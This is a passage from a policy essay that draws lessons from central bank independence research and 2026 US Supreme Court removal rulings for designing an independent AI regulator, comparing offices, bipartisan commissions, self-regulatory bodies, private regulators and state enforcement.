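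The drawback of a stricter banker is that output falls further when an unexpected shock hits the economy. Suppose a jump in oil prices would reduce output by 3 per cent if the bank did nothing. A banker who shares society's λ would let inflation rise by 1 percentage point, which would limit the fall in output to 2 per cent. The stricter banker would let inflation rise by less than 0.3 points, and output would fall by 2.7 per cent.

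With these numbers, appointing the stricter banker still leaves society better off, by its own preferences, unless the typical shock (its standard deviation) is larger than 6.6 per cent of output, which would be enormous. But a banker who cared only about inflation, with λ at zero, would do better than the one with λ at 0.1 only if the typical shock were below about 1.4 per cent. Rogoff proved more generally that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

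A lower inflation target may be a remedy with fewer drawbacks. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that, in the simplest case, a bank with ordinary preferences and a suitably low target does better than Rogoff's strict banker. In the example above, the target would be minus 2 per cent. The bank would overshoot it by 2 points on average, producing zero inflation, and would still respond to an oil shock as society would wish. A government might struggle to explain a target that it expects the bank to miss. Still, when the goal is a number, a legislature can adjust it to correct for officials' known leanings, without finding officials with unusual preferences.

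### Whether independence lowered inflation

To test the theory, researchers first had to measure independence. In 1992, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published the most influential index, which scored central bank statutes on sixteen features, such as how long the governor serves, who can dismiss the governor, who sets policy and how much the bank may lend to the government. Ana Carolina Garriga and Davide Romelli later built similar indexes for many more countries and years. Romelli found that after 2016 countries increased their central bank's legal independence in 35 cases and reduced it in only 7, according to IMFS (2026), a monetary research institute in Frankfurt. But the scoring takes judgement. Eijffinger and de Haan note in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* that some central banks receive strikingly different scores from different indexes, even though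 most of the indexes descend from the 1992 original.

The early results were encouraging. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. The correlation between independence and low inflation from 1955 to 1988 was nearly perfect. Growth, unemployment and real interest rates were about the same regardless of how independent the bank was. Both findings match the model's predictions.

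Data from sixteen countries can't establish what caused what, though. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that the financial industry dislikes inflation and, where it has political influence, secures both low inflation and an independent central bank. The industry's influence, rather than the statute, would then explain the low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) compared more countries, controlled for other differences such as openness to trade, and found that independence explained little. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* adds that some of the data mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, when central banks behave quite differently whatever their statutes require.

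Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 of these studies. They found significant publication bias, meaning that journals prefer papers that report an effect, but they still found a genuine effect on inflation after allowing for that bias. However, researchers have had trouble finding the effect consistently across groups of countries and periods, according to *Central bank independence and inflation* (2023).

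Politics may explain the uneven results. Acemoglu, Querubín and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, expected reform to do little where courts and legislatures already restrain the executive, because inflation there is usually modest. Britain, for example, had low inflation before the Bank of England became independent in 1998. They also expected little where a ruler faces hardly any restraint and can ignore the new law. Zimbabwe gave its central bank more autonomy in 1995, but hyperinflation followed. Reform should do most in between, where politicians can make bad policy but cannot undo every reform.

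They tested this on 52 countries from 1972 to 2005. Across all of them, reform was associated with lower inflation, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 25 countries with intermediate restraints, the difference was about twice as large and close to significant. Reform had no visible effect in the 19 countries with strong restraints. The evidence is poorer for countries with the weakest restraints, since there were only eight and most of the tests could not distinguish them from the middle group. The results also can't establish that reform lowered inflation, because governments often reformed the bank as part of a wider campaign against inflation, and in several countries inflation was already falling.

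More recent studies, using longer data, find more benefit from independence. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025), in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, examined 155 countries between 1972 and 2023 and found that reforms made central banks more disciplined and more credible. The benefits came slowly. The average reform raised credibility by 6 per cent after ten years, according to the Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026). Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, likewise found a much larger effect on inflation in the long run than in the short run. According to Sussman and Yafeh, English borrowing costs were also slow to fall after 1688. A legislature that expects companies to trust a new independent AI regulator within a year or two will probably be disappointed.

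### What Nixon's pressure cost

Comparisons between countries don't show what happens when a politician pressures a central bank that is supposed to be independent. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to identify more than 800 meetings and calls with officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Richard Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton had 6. In each of the last two quarters of 1971, with an election coming, Nixon spoke 17 times with his friend Arthur Burns, the Fed's chairman, and pressed him to make borrowing cheaper.

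A president may call the Fed for innocent reasons, such as to ask for advice in a recession, so the number of contacts alone is weak evidence of political pressure. Drechsel therefore used a statistical model of the economy that identifies pressure when contacts increase, interest rates fall and prices start to rise. The model also assumes that pressure was the main reason for the burst of contacts in late 1971. By this estimate, pressing the Fed half as hard as Nixon did, for six months, raises prices by about 7 per cent over the following decade. Drechsel found little sign that output or employment rose.

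The method assumes that prices rise at first, so the informative results are how far they rose, how long the rise lasted and the lack of a boost to output. Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, which could have caused inflation by itself. Drechsel checked this by looking for a general inflationary shock in 1971 without using the data on contacts, and found only a brief rise in prices.

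Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, studied a group of mostly emerging economies after their governments replaced central bank governors for political reasons. Interest rates fell and inflation rose, as Drechsel would predict, but unlike Drechsel, they found that the economy also grew faster for up to two years. The two findings may be compatible. Drechsel found that pressure on the Fed had an unusually strong effect on the inflation people expected, and in Barro and Gordon's model, expected inflation does not raise output. Where people are slower to expect inflation, a politician may get a short boom and leave a successor to deal with the consequences, which makes interference more tempting.

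### When the law and the practice differ

Statutes are easy to score but may not show how independent a central bank is in practice. Turkey's central bank was independent on paper when President Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, repeatedly replaced its governors. Murat Uysal lasted sixteen months from July 2019, and the next governor, Naci Ağbal, lasted a little over four. According to The Signal (2025), Erdoğan removed five governors in five years and then clashed with the country's top court over his right to do so. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti had anticipated this kind of gap, so they also counted how often governors changed. They reasoned that a governor who can expect to be out within a year or two will not defy the president for long.

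Bolhuis and colleagues read press reports on 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024 and judged 38 per cent of the changes political. The share was 48 per cent in emerging markets and 13 per cent in advanced economies. Governors who left in a political change had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the others. The frequency of political changes had no visible connection with the bank's legal independence, but it was related to expected inflation, which ran above target in countries where most changes were political.

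A government that can appoint a loyal governor doesn't need to dismiss one. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) studied 317 appointments in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020, rating each new governor's independence from career histories, press coverage and a survey of 262 economists. Countries that had strengthened their central bank independence laws did not appoint more independent governors. Where the bank had gained control of monetary policy, reforms meant to protect the governor from politicians were associated with *more* political appointments. This is probably because governments gain more from choosing the governor when the bank can set policy freely.

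A one-standard-deviation increase in a central bank governor's independence was associated with inflation 0.46 percentage points lower and a chance of a sovereign debt crisis 4.1 points lower. Ioannidou and colleagues caution that governments may make political appointments because inflation and debt are already a problem. Investors seem to think the person matters, since government bonds gained slightly when a country announced a more independent governor.

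This tendency was weaker in countries that were trying to join the European Union or had borrowed from the International Monetary Fund, presumably because an outside institution was watching and could withhold membership or loans. Rogoff, quoted by Eijffinger and de Haan in The Unassuming Economist's *Central bank independence*, wrote that "the letter of the law has little meaning if political support is lacking". Stasavage reached much the same conclusion about English debt.

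Long-established independence can come under attack too. *The quiet erosion of central bank independence* (Schnabel, 2026) recounts how Jerome Powell used his final press conference as Fed chair to warn of "legal attacks" on the institution. The US Supreme Court has also suggested that the Fed differs from other independent agencies, so a new agency could not count on the same status.

Politicians who lose control of one policy tool may also use another to get what they want, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the seesaw effect. When President Misael Pastrana of Colombia needed political support in the 1970s, he could direct the central bank to lend cheaply to favoured firms. In the mid-1990s President Ernesto Samper, who was in even deeper political trouble, faced an independent central bank and spent more on public wages and the military instead. In their data, government spending tended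 to rise in the same countries where central bank reform had lowered inflation, though the spending result is less robust than the inflation result.

The same could easily happen in AI. A president who cannot instruct the AI regulator still has export controls, government contracts and the tax authority. The FRONTIER Act's ban on using other powers against catastrophic risk is a partial attempt to stop presidents from turning to such tools instead.

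### Whether AI regulators have the same problem

Independence makes sense as a remedy only if politicians would otherwise break promises they ought to keep. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* applies the inflation argument to rules for banks, and the argument carries over to AI fairly well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can skip safety work that would cost 5, and that the resulting model causes expected harm of 20 to the public. By the time anyone finds out, hospitals and businesses depend on the model, and halting it would cost a total of 50, including 20 to the developer. A government that honestly weighs the harm against the cost of halting leaves the model running. The developer foresees this and skips the work.

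Suppose the decision belongs instead to a regulator that gives harm to the public triple weight, much as Rogoff's banker overweights inflation. It values the harm at 60, which is more than 50, so it would halt the model. The developer would rather spend 5 on safety work than lose 20 from a halt, so it does the work and the regulator never has to act.

The strict regulator does worse when a careful developer does the work and the model is still faulty. It halts the model at a cost of 50, when leaving it running would have cost only 20. If this happens with probability *p*, the expected cost to society is 5 + 50*p* under the strict regulator and 20 under the lenient government, so the strict regulator is better only if *p* is below 30 per cent. The case for the strict regulator is weaker still if its tests are so poor that it also halts sound models.

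So a commitment problem exists, and a stubborn regulator might solve it. Central banks, however, had advantages that an AI regulator would lack.

Anyone can check a central bank's work against the inflation figures that statistics offices publish every month, and Acemoglu and colleagues chose central banks for their study partly because the reform had a clear target. But an AI regulator's main job is to prevent rare disasters. Suppose a good regulator reduces the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is then 90 per cent with the good regulator and 82 per cent with a useless one. Either country will most likely have a clean record, so voters could not tell from it which regulator they had. The regulator could be judged on smaller things, such as how many faults it found before release, but officials might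 then concentrate on whatever is easy to count.

Central bankers also know roughly what they are trading off. They disagree about how much output is lost in lowering inflation by a point, but they have decades of data and one main instrument. An AI regulator has to weigh the chance of an attack or an accident against delayed medicines, lost competition and perhaps a rival country's lead, with no agreed way to compare them. Rogoff's remedy requires the appointing government to know how the banker's priorities should differ from society's, and roughly by how much. Society is too divided over AI for "stricter than society" to have a clear meaning, since some people think any sensible official would halt development altogether, while others think even requiring a licence goes too far.

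An AI regulator's decisions would also single out far fewer parties than a central bank's. An interest rate applies to every borrower in the country, so a central banker cannot use it to ruin one critic. An AI regulator would deal with perhaps a dozen companies, whose owners have known political views and, often, political allies. This makes protection from politicians more valuable than for a central bank, because a president has more to gain from interfering. It also makes an unaccountable regulator more dangerous, because its own officials can favour or punish particular companies. Independence blocks a minister's orders but does not restrain an official who already shares the minister's grudge, and Ioannidou and colleagues found that governments are good at appointing such people.

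Posen argues that central banks keep their independence partly because powerful banks and investors dislike inflation. If he is right, an AI regulator also needs a powerful group to defend it. AI developers would probably defend it against a president who wanted to use it as a weapon, but they have much less reason to do so when a president wants it to go easy on them. Insurers, large business customers and rival governments might defend it in that case, though none of them has yet shown the steady interest in AI safety that bondholders have in stable prices.

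### When a democracy may delegate

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may properly give power to officials whom politicians cannot direct. The legislature must be able to state the goal, and society's preferences about it should be reasonably settled. Politicians must find it hard to stick to the policy themselves. People should be confident that the agency's tools will work, and there should be outside experts who can judge the agency. It should not have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses. Tucker also asks whether the legislature can oversee the agency properly and whether society will respect the agency's leaders enough to make a good reputation worth having.

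Setting interest rates meets most of these conditions, at least in ordinary times. AI regulation meets some of them for some tasks. One is the narrow job of stopping models that could help someone kill large numbers of people. Few voters want such models on the market, and a politician under pressure from a large employer might well let one through. A legislature can also describe the harm, as the FRONTIER Act does in its definition of catastrophic risk, but it has more trouble saying how small the chance of that harm must be. A limit of one in ten thousand a year would be a clear goal, but nobody could tell with today's tests whether a model met it.

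The condition about tools is the hardest to meet, even for this narrow job. Central bankers know that a large enough rise in interest rates will eventually slow the economy, but an AI regulator cannot be nearly as sure that a model that passed its tests is safe. Better testing methods would therefore make the regulator more competent and strengthen the case for its independence.

Broader mandates fail for other reasons. Whether a chatbot may give one-sided answers about an election and how many jobs a country should be willing to lose to automation are questions of values. Deciding which companies may build the most capable models could shift wealth and political power far more than any interest-rate decision. By Tucker's reasoning, elected politicians should settle such questions openly, even if they do it badly. A statute that gave an independent body the task of making AI "safe and beneficial"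 would leave all of these questions to that body.

Tucker also wants the legislature to decide in advance what happens in an emergency, when officials may reach the limit of their powers and have to improvise. That advice fits AI particularly well, because an order to shut down a model that millions of people use needs more political authority than any other order, yet may have to be issued within hours.

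### The democratic objection

Even a well-designed independent body is open to the objection that voters can't remove its officials for a bad decision, while the politicians they can remove will deny responsibility for it. The objection is stronger for AI because the officials would probably come from a small professional community with its own views about how dangerous the technology is, and citizens who think those views overstate or understate the danger would have nobody to vote against.

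The standard reply is that delegation is itself a democratic choice. An elected legislature sets the goal, decides how to appoint the officials and can repeal the law. Voters who want low inflation next year, and know that their government will be tempted to give them something else, do not lose control by limiting its power over monetary policy, because doing so gets them what they wanted. Some evidence supports this. Jung and colleagues found that independence worked best in democracies, where central banks have to answer to the public. Accountability and independence seem to reinforce each other, at least in monetary policy.

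But the reply works only if the legislature has made a real choice. When a statute requires the Bank of England to keep inflation at the government's target, Parliament has set the goal and can see whether the Bank obeyed. An AI regulator required to prevent "unreasonable risk" would have to decide what is reasonable, so the legislature would have left most of the decision to officials. Repeal is also a weak safeguard when it takes years and one party can block it. Eijffinger and de Haan think that accountability should include some power to sanction the central bank, so explaining a decision to a committee is not enough.

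Britain lets ministers overrule its central bank, but only in public. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can direct the Bank of England on monetary policy by an order that it must put before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. A government that uses this power therefore has to take the blame if inflation follows.

An AI law could divide the work similarly. Elected legislators would decide which harms the regulator must prevent and, as far as it can be measured, how much risk is too much. Officials whom ministers cannot instruct would test models and decide whether each one breaks the rules, because a president's friends and enemies have the most at stake in those decisions. A minister could overrule them only through a published order that gave reasons and expired quickly unless the legislature confirmed it. These limits should apply whether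 the minister wants to block a model or allow it.

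## Choosing where the body sits and who can dismiss its leaders

Dividing the work this way depends on officials who can refuse a president and keep their jobs. Congress can probably no longer put such officials in charge of an American regulator. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* to strike down the for-cause removal protection of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. The statute had let a president dismiss the five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

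### Why the FTC lost its protection

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused them of none of these faults, saying only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, citing *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision that upheld the same protection for FTC commissioners. Congress had since relied on that precedent to create dozens of agencies.

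Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, overruled the 1935 decision. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone and so acts through other officers. Roberts reasoned that the president can answer to voters for their actions only if he can dismiss them. The 1935 decision had avoided this conclusion by treating the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues them in court, all of which is executive work. An AI regulator with real enforcement powers would do at least one of these things and probably all of them.

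The majority also doubted that the old protection had kept politics out of the agency. Roberts wrote that an agency that doesn't answer to the president often ends up answering to Congress. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, described the background of William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case. Humphrey, a former congressman, seems to have got the job mainly through party loyalty. He also had close ties to northwestern lumber companies, which an FTC investigation had embarrassed a few years before. The protection that stopped Franklin Roosevelt from controlling the commission also protected a commissioner who had good reason to be lenient with the lumber industry.

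Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that the Constitution values stability and impartial enforcement as well as accountability to the president, and that for most of the country's history Congress and presidents had decided how to balance them. She warned that if an agency's leaders had no protection from dismissal, a president could use the agency against enemies and to grant favours to allies. She also pointed out that presidents had always had influence over the FTC, since they choose its chair and can put pressure on its budget.

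Her last point is easy to check. With five seats and seven-year terms, about 5 × 4/7 = 2.9 seats come up for appointment during a four-year presidency, even if nobody leaves early, so a president could usually expect a majority by the end of one term. At the Federal Reserve, which has seven governors with fourteen-year terms, the figure is 7 × 4/14 = 2. Trump would have had an FTC majority in 2025 without dismissing anyone, as soon as the Senate confirmed a replacement for the departing chair. The dismissals removed the minority commissioners, who could read the agency's files and publish dissents. For a company worried about political misuse, losing them may matter more than losing the majority.

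### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to leave the Federal Reserve's governors with the kind of protection from dismissal it had just taken from the FTC's commissioners. In August 2025 Trump had tried to dismiss one of the governors, Lisa Cook, after another official accused her of mortgage fraud. No president had dismissed a governor in the central bank's 111 years. Roberts again wrote for the majority, this time joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the three justices who had dissented in *Slaughter*.

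His argument was mostly historical. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless, and it realised that it would have to limit its own power. It gave the job of maintaining a sound currency to a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. The directors of the First Bank of the United States (1791) did too. At the Second Bank (1816), the president appointed only five of the 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton had argued that even the suspicion of political manipulation would destroy a public bank's credit. The remedy, as in England after 1688, was to take the decision away from whoever would be tempted to abuse it.

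The majority held that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, though the exchange could take place in writing. A social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet that standard. Courts can also review the president's reasons and keep a governor in office while the case continues. The majority set a substantial threshold for "cause" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job, but it did not fully define the term. It did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and the president may try again with proper notice.

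Without review by the courts, a president could search any official's past for a pretext to remove them, and a governor would have that in mind at every vote. Drafters in places where the American constitutional rule does not apply, such as a state legislature or a foreign parliament, can still learn from *Cook* that a removal clause protects officials much better if it comes with notice, a hearing and a judge who can restore the official quickly.

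Two of the dissenters disputed the historical argument. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the early banks had no sovereign power and did not regulate other banks, and that the Federal Reserve's architects had copied the German Reichsbank instead. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two decisions. She asked how history could also support an exception if the president must control every agency that enforces a law against private parties. She added that the majority had not said whether the Federal Reserve was the only exception.

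### Why a new AI agency would probably not qualify

A lawyer for an AI agency could plausibly argue that developers must trust the regulator with their secrets, and that suspicion of political control would destroy that trust, much as Hamilton feared it would for his bank. But the majority in *Cook* relied on a tradition of independent central banking as well as on the usefulness of independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that another agency might have to find its own founding-era precedent. That could be hard for an AI agency, because the United States of the 1790s had banks but nothing much like an inspectorate for dangerous technology.

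Nuclear safety is probably the nearest modern comparison to AI oversight, and Sotomayor listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies likely to lose their independence. Congress also could not simply give AI oversight to the Federal Reserve. The majority said in a footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could assign the Fed new regulatory powers only loosely connected with monetary policy.

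Roberts and Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities. If the three dissenters in *Slaughter* would support a protected AI agency and the other justices would not, the agency would survive only if both men found a second exception to a rule they had just laid down. They might, but Congress would be unwise to build a regulator that depends on it.

### Powers that are easier to give than to take back

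Gorsuch agreed that the president must be able to dismiss the commissioners, but he was alarmed by the powers the president would gain with them. For ninety years Congress had given independent agencies broad powers to write rules and decide disputes, apparently assuming that no president would control them. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means* calls this the "bargain thesis". The agencies have now lost their independence but kept those powers. Gorsuch imagined a business out of favour with the White House. It might survive an investigation by the broadcasting regulator, but then face a new FTC rule against one of its standard practices, a workplace-safety case and a prosecution for a crime that the securities regulator had just created.

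An AI developer could end up in this position fairly easily, because its data centres, share sales and government contracts already bring it before several agencies. A new AI regulator would be another, with better access to the company's secrets than the others have.

Gorsuch also noted that a power can be harder for Congress to take back than to grant. Congress can grant it by a simple majority, but a president who likes the power will veto its repeal. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. One way to avoid this is to make the strongest powers expire after a few years. A president who wanted to keep them would then need a majority in Congress to renew them, and could not preserve them with a veto.

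His own solution was for the courts to enforce the limits on what Congress may delegate and to send more disputes to independent judges and juries. Just Security's *Justice Gorsuch's Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress* objects that he responds to excessive presidential power by enlarging the power of the courts instead of limiting the president. The objection is fair, but drafters still have to account for his view. A statute that tells an AI agency to prevent "unreasonable" risks is open to a legal challenge that a precise list of forbidden harms might survive.

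### An office or a commission

The FRONTIER Act would put its Under Secretary inside the Commerce Department. A departmental office can act quickly because one person gives the orders, and if it shuts down the wrong model, voters know whom to blame. Roberts valued a single chain of command for much the same reason. But the Secretary of Commerce also promotes American exports and has other dealings with the companies the office would oversee. The Secretary could suggest delaying an investigation in a phone call that would leave little trace.

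Before June 2026, the obvious alternative was a commission whose members were protected from dismissal without cause. The president could now dismiss the members of either kind of body, so the case for a commission rests on what several people can do that one cannot. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the tools Congress still appears to have. Congress can require a quorum, the minimum number of members needed for the agency to act, and more than a bare majority for a decision. The Senate can refuse to confirm a president's nominees. Congress can also prescribe procedures, such as giving notice and taking evidence before making a rule.

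Suppose an AI commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes for any order. A president who wants to punish a company then needs at least one member of the other party to agree. He can dismiss the two opposing members, but the three who remain cannot issue an order, and the Senate has to confirm any replacements. If orders needed only a simple majority and there were no quorum rule, the remaining three could still issue them.

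The same rule also makes the commission easy to disable. A president who wants to protect a company, or the whole industry, can dismiss two members and leave their seats empty. Something similar happened at the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions. Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, which left the board with two members, one short of its quorum, and unable to decide cases for most of that year.

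Congress could reduce this problem by deciding in advance what happens when the commission cannot act. If developers need permission to release a model, an empty commission stops releases, and the companies will lobby hard to have the seats filled. A careless developer would benefit from the vacancies if the rule instead allowed releases unless the commission objected. A middle course would keep existing orders and reporting duties in force and let another body, such as a court or a state, enforce them until the commission has a quorum again. The four-vote rule should probably apply only to lasting orders, because getting the vote of a member of each party may take too long when the commission needs to stop an attack in progress.

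### Officials a president might still be unable to dismiss

The majority in *Slaughter* cited an earlier distinction between suing to enforce the law, which is executive, and gathering information to help Congress legislate, which may not be. It did not say that every public body exercises executive power. Congress could use that distinction to create its own expert office to study AI models and publish its findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, already works roughly like this. Its head serves a fifteen-year term, and the president cannot dismiss him.

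Such an office could publish evidence that a model was safe, which would make a politically motivated shutdown harder to defend. It could also embarrass an administration that ignored a dangerous model. But it could not punish anyone, and if Congress gave it power to enter a developer's laboratory without consent, a court might decide that it was enforcing the law. Its staff would also answer to members of Congress, who have companies they want to protect and political enemies of their own.

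Judges are a safer choice for the most severe decisions. Ordinary federal judges hold office for life, and no president can dismiss them. The majority left open whether judges of specialised tribunals, such as the Tax Court, may also be protected from dismissal, so a small AI court with technical knowledge may be possible. Sotomayor could not see why such tribunals would be exempt when the majority treats an agency's own hearings as executive. Until that is settled, a law that leaves lasting shutdown orders to an ordinary court is less likely to be struck down.

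Protection from dismissal is also uncertain for lower-ranking officials. Older decisions allow Congress to protect some officers whom a department head appoints, and *Slaughter* did not overrule them. The chief scientist of an AI office might therefore keep some protection even though the office's head has none. But the Congressional Research Service warns that the majority's reasoning puts those decisions in doubt. Presidents can also weaken protection by reclassifying jobs. Gorsuch noted that the administration had moved tens of thousands of posts, in both ordinary departments and independent agencies, into a category with weaker civil service protection. Protecting these lower-ranking officials may prove more important than protecting the head, because the people who run the tests matter at least as much as the person who signs the order.

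### A self-regulatory organisation

If the president controls public regulators, much of the work could also be put outside the government. The usual model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that licenses and disciplines American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Treasury was backing a plan for an AI body of this kind in July 2026, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also proposed one. Such a body can pay engineers more and revise technical rules faster than a government office can. The president has no obvious power to dismiss its staff.

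But the Constitution limits what a private body may do. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which producers could only propose prices and a government agency decided. The SEC similarly approves FINRA's rules and reviews its penalties. Even so, in 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

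A private AI regulator would therefore need a government agency above it, and the president could dismiss that agency's leaders. The SEC is already in this position. Its statute never contained a removal clause, as Gorsuch observed, though people had generally assumed its members were protected. Congress also cannot solve the problem by having the agency appoint the private board and then protecting the leaders of both from dismissal. It did something similar for the board that oversees company auditors, and the Supreme Court struck down the double protection in 2010.

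A private body can still create delay and a paper trail. A president who wanted to ruin a developer would have to get the supervising agency to reject the private body's decision and explain why, instead of telling a subordinate what to do. That would be a real obstacle if the private staff wanted to resist, but they may have little reason to when the target competes with the firms that pay them.

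Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid when a self-regulatory body has few members. FINRA, which regulates US brokerages, has more than 3,000 member firms, so most of them gain little when it expels one. A frontier AI body might have ten, and every decision would help or hurt a direct competitor of the companies on its board. Giving most of the seats to people independent of those companies would help, but they would still depend on the companies for technical advice.

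Self-regulation in finance has a mixed record at best. American auditors largely policed themselves until Enron collapsed in 2001 and Congress created the public oversight board. A review that FINRA commissioned found in 2009 that its examiners had missed chances to uncover a multibillion-dollar fraud by the financier Allen Stanford. Government supervisors missed frauds too, including Bernard Madoff's. This history gives little support to the hope that an industry will catch its own worst members because it knows the business, though it also doesn't show that public regulators always do better.

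### A board that only writes standards

Accounting has a more modest version of the same idea, and the law professor Stavros Gadinis has proposed it as a model for AI. A private board of experts writes standards for how companies measure and report their finances, and public authorities decide whether to make those standards compulsory. An AI board could do the same for safety tests. It might specify how to check whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and let governments decide what to do about a model that fails.

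The international accounting board had to be restructured twice. It began in 1973 as a committee of national accountancy bodies. In 2001 a reform replaced it with a smaller board of experts, who were chosen by trustees and were supposed to put the public interest ahead of the profession's. Nobody had settled who the trustees answered to, and in 2009 a second reform added a monitoring board of public securities regulators with a say in choosing the trustees.

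The financial crisis came between the two reforms. In October 2008 European governments wanted to let banks avoid reporting some of their losses, and the European Commission threatened to change the rules on its own. The board gave way within days, skipping its normal public consultation, because politicians could stop using its standards even though they could not dismiss its members. An AI standards board should expect similar pressure the first time a model that a government badly wants fails one of its tests.

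Still, a board of this kind would do little damage if the wrong people controlled it, because it could not fine a company or halt a model. It is also more likely to stay outside the rule in *Slaughter*, as long as a public agency adopts each standard separately. A law that automatically made every future standard binding would give the private board legislative power, and courts might well object.

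### Competing private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes having several private regulators instead of one. The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private firms to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these firms and follow its rules. Officials would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed its targets.

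Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) proposes letting developers choose whether to join an approved private body. Those that met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their models caused. This is a strong reason to join, but it would remove victims' route to compensation and one of the few checks on a private body that approves models too readily.

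Competition among private regulators works well against political misuse. A developer whose regulator treats it unfairly can move to another, and a president who wants to hurt the developer has to pressure all the regulators or the agency that licenses them. But a developer can also leave a regulator for being strict, and a private regulator with three or four possible clients can hardly afford to lose one.

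Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring outcomes. For common harms, such as fraud committed with a chatbot, officials could compare the regulators' records after a year or two. They could not do this for rare catastrophes, because a clean record would be weak evidence that a regulator is good. Private regulators therefore look more suitable for frequent, measurable problems than for the dangers that led Congress to draft the FRONTIER Act.

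### States as a second enforcer

A president cannot dismiss state officials, so after *Slaughter* the states are a far more valuable check on a federal regulator that refuses to act. In most states, voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so even the governor cannot stop a case. California's attorney general can already enforce the state's frontier AI law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

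Adding a second enforcer makes inaction less likely but abuse more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the federal government has a 50 per cent chance of pursuing a serious violation by a company it likes. If there is an independent 40 per cent chance that some state will pursue it, the chance that somebody acts rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70 per cent. Now suppose that each of five ambitious attorneys general has an independent 5 per cent chance of bringing an abusive case against a given company. The chance of at least one such case is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

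How much that matters depends on what the states can do. An abusive lawsuit is expensive, but a judge can throw it out. If five states could each halt a model, the most hostile one would decide for the whole country. It makes sense to let states demand reports and sue for fines, and to leave emergency shutdowns to the federal government. The FRONTIER Act divides the work roughly this way. But a federal lawsuit would put a state's lawsuit on hold, so a court should be able to let the state continue when the federal case is not serious.

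For the United States, then, no single location gives a regulator both strong powers and safe leadership. The most promising arrangement is probably a commission that needs votes from both parties to issue lasting orders. Judges would decide the most severe cases, and states could sue when the commission does nothing. Expert testers should work somewhere the commission's leaders can't silence them. This arrangement would be slower than a single office and would need a separate emergency procedure.

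### Europe and Britain

The European Union did not create an independent AI regulator, although it faces no equivalent of *Slaughter*. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has no separate legal existence. The Commission holds the powers over general-purpose models and relies on the Office's staff to use them. The Office's head is a Commission official without the protected term that a central bank governor has.

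The commissioners at the top do have some protection from national governments. The EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government, and a single member state cannot dismiss one. This makes it hard for France, say, to order an investigation of an American company or to stop one into a French company. The Commission's president can demand a commissioner's resignation, and the European Parliament can force out the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. These rules do much less to protect an investigation from the Commission's own priorities. The Commission also negotiates trade agreements, so it could be tempted to treat an American developer leniently in return for lower tariffs on European cars.

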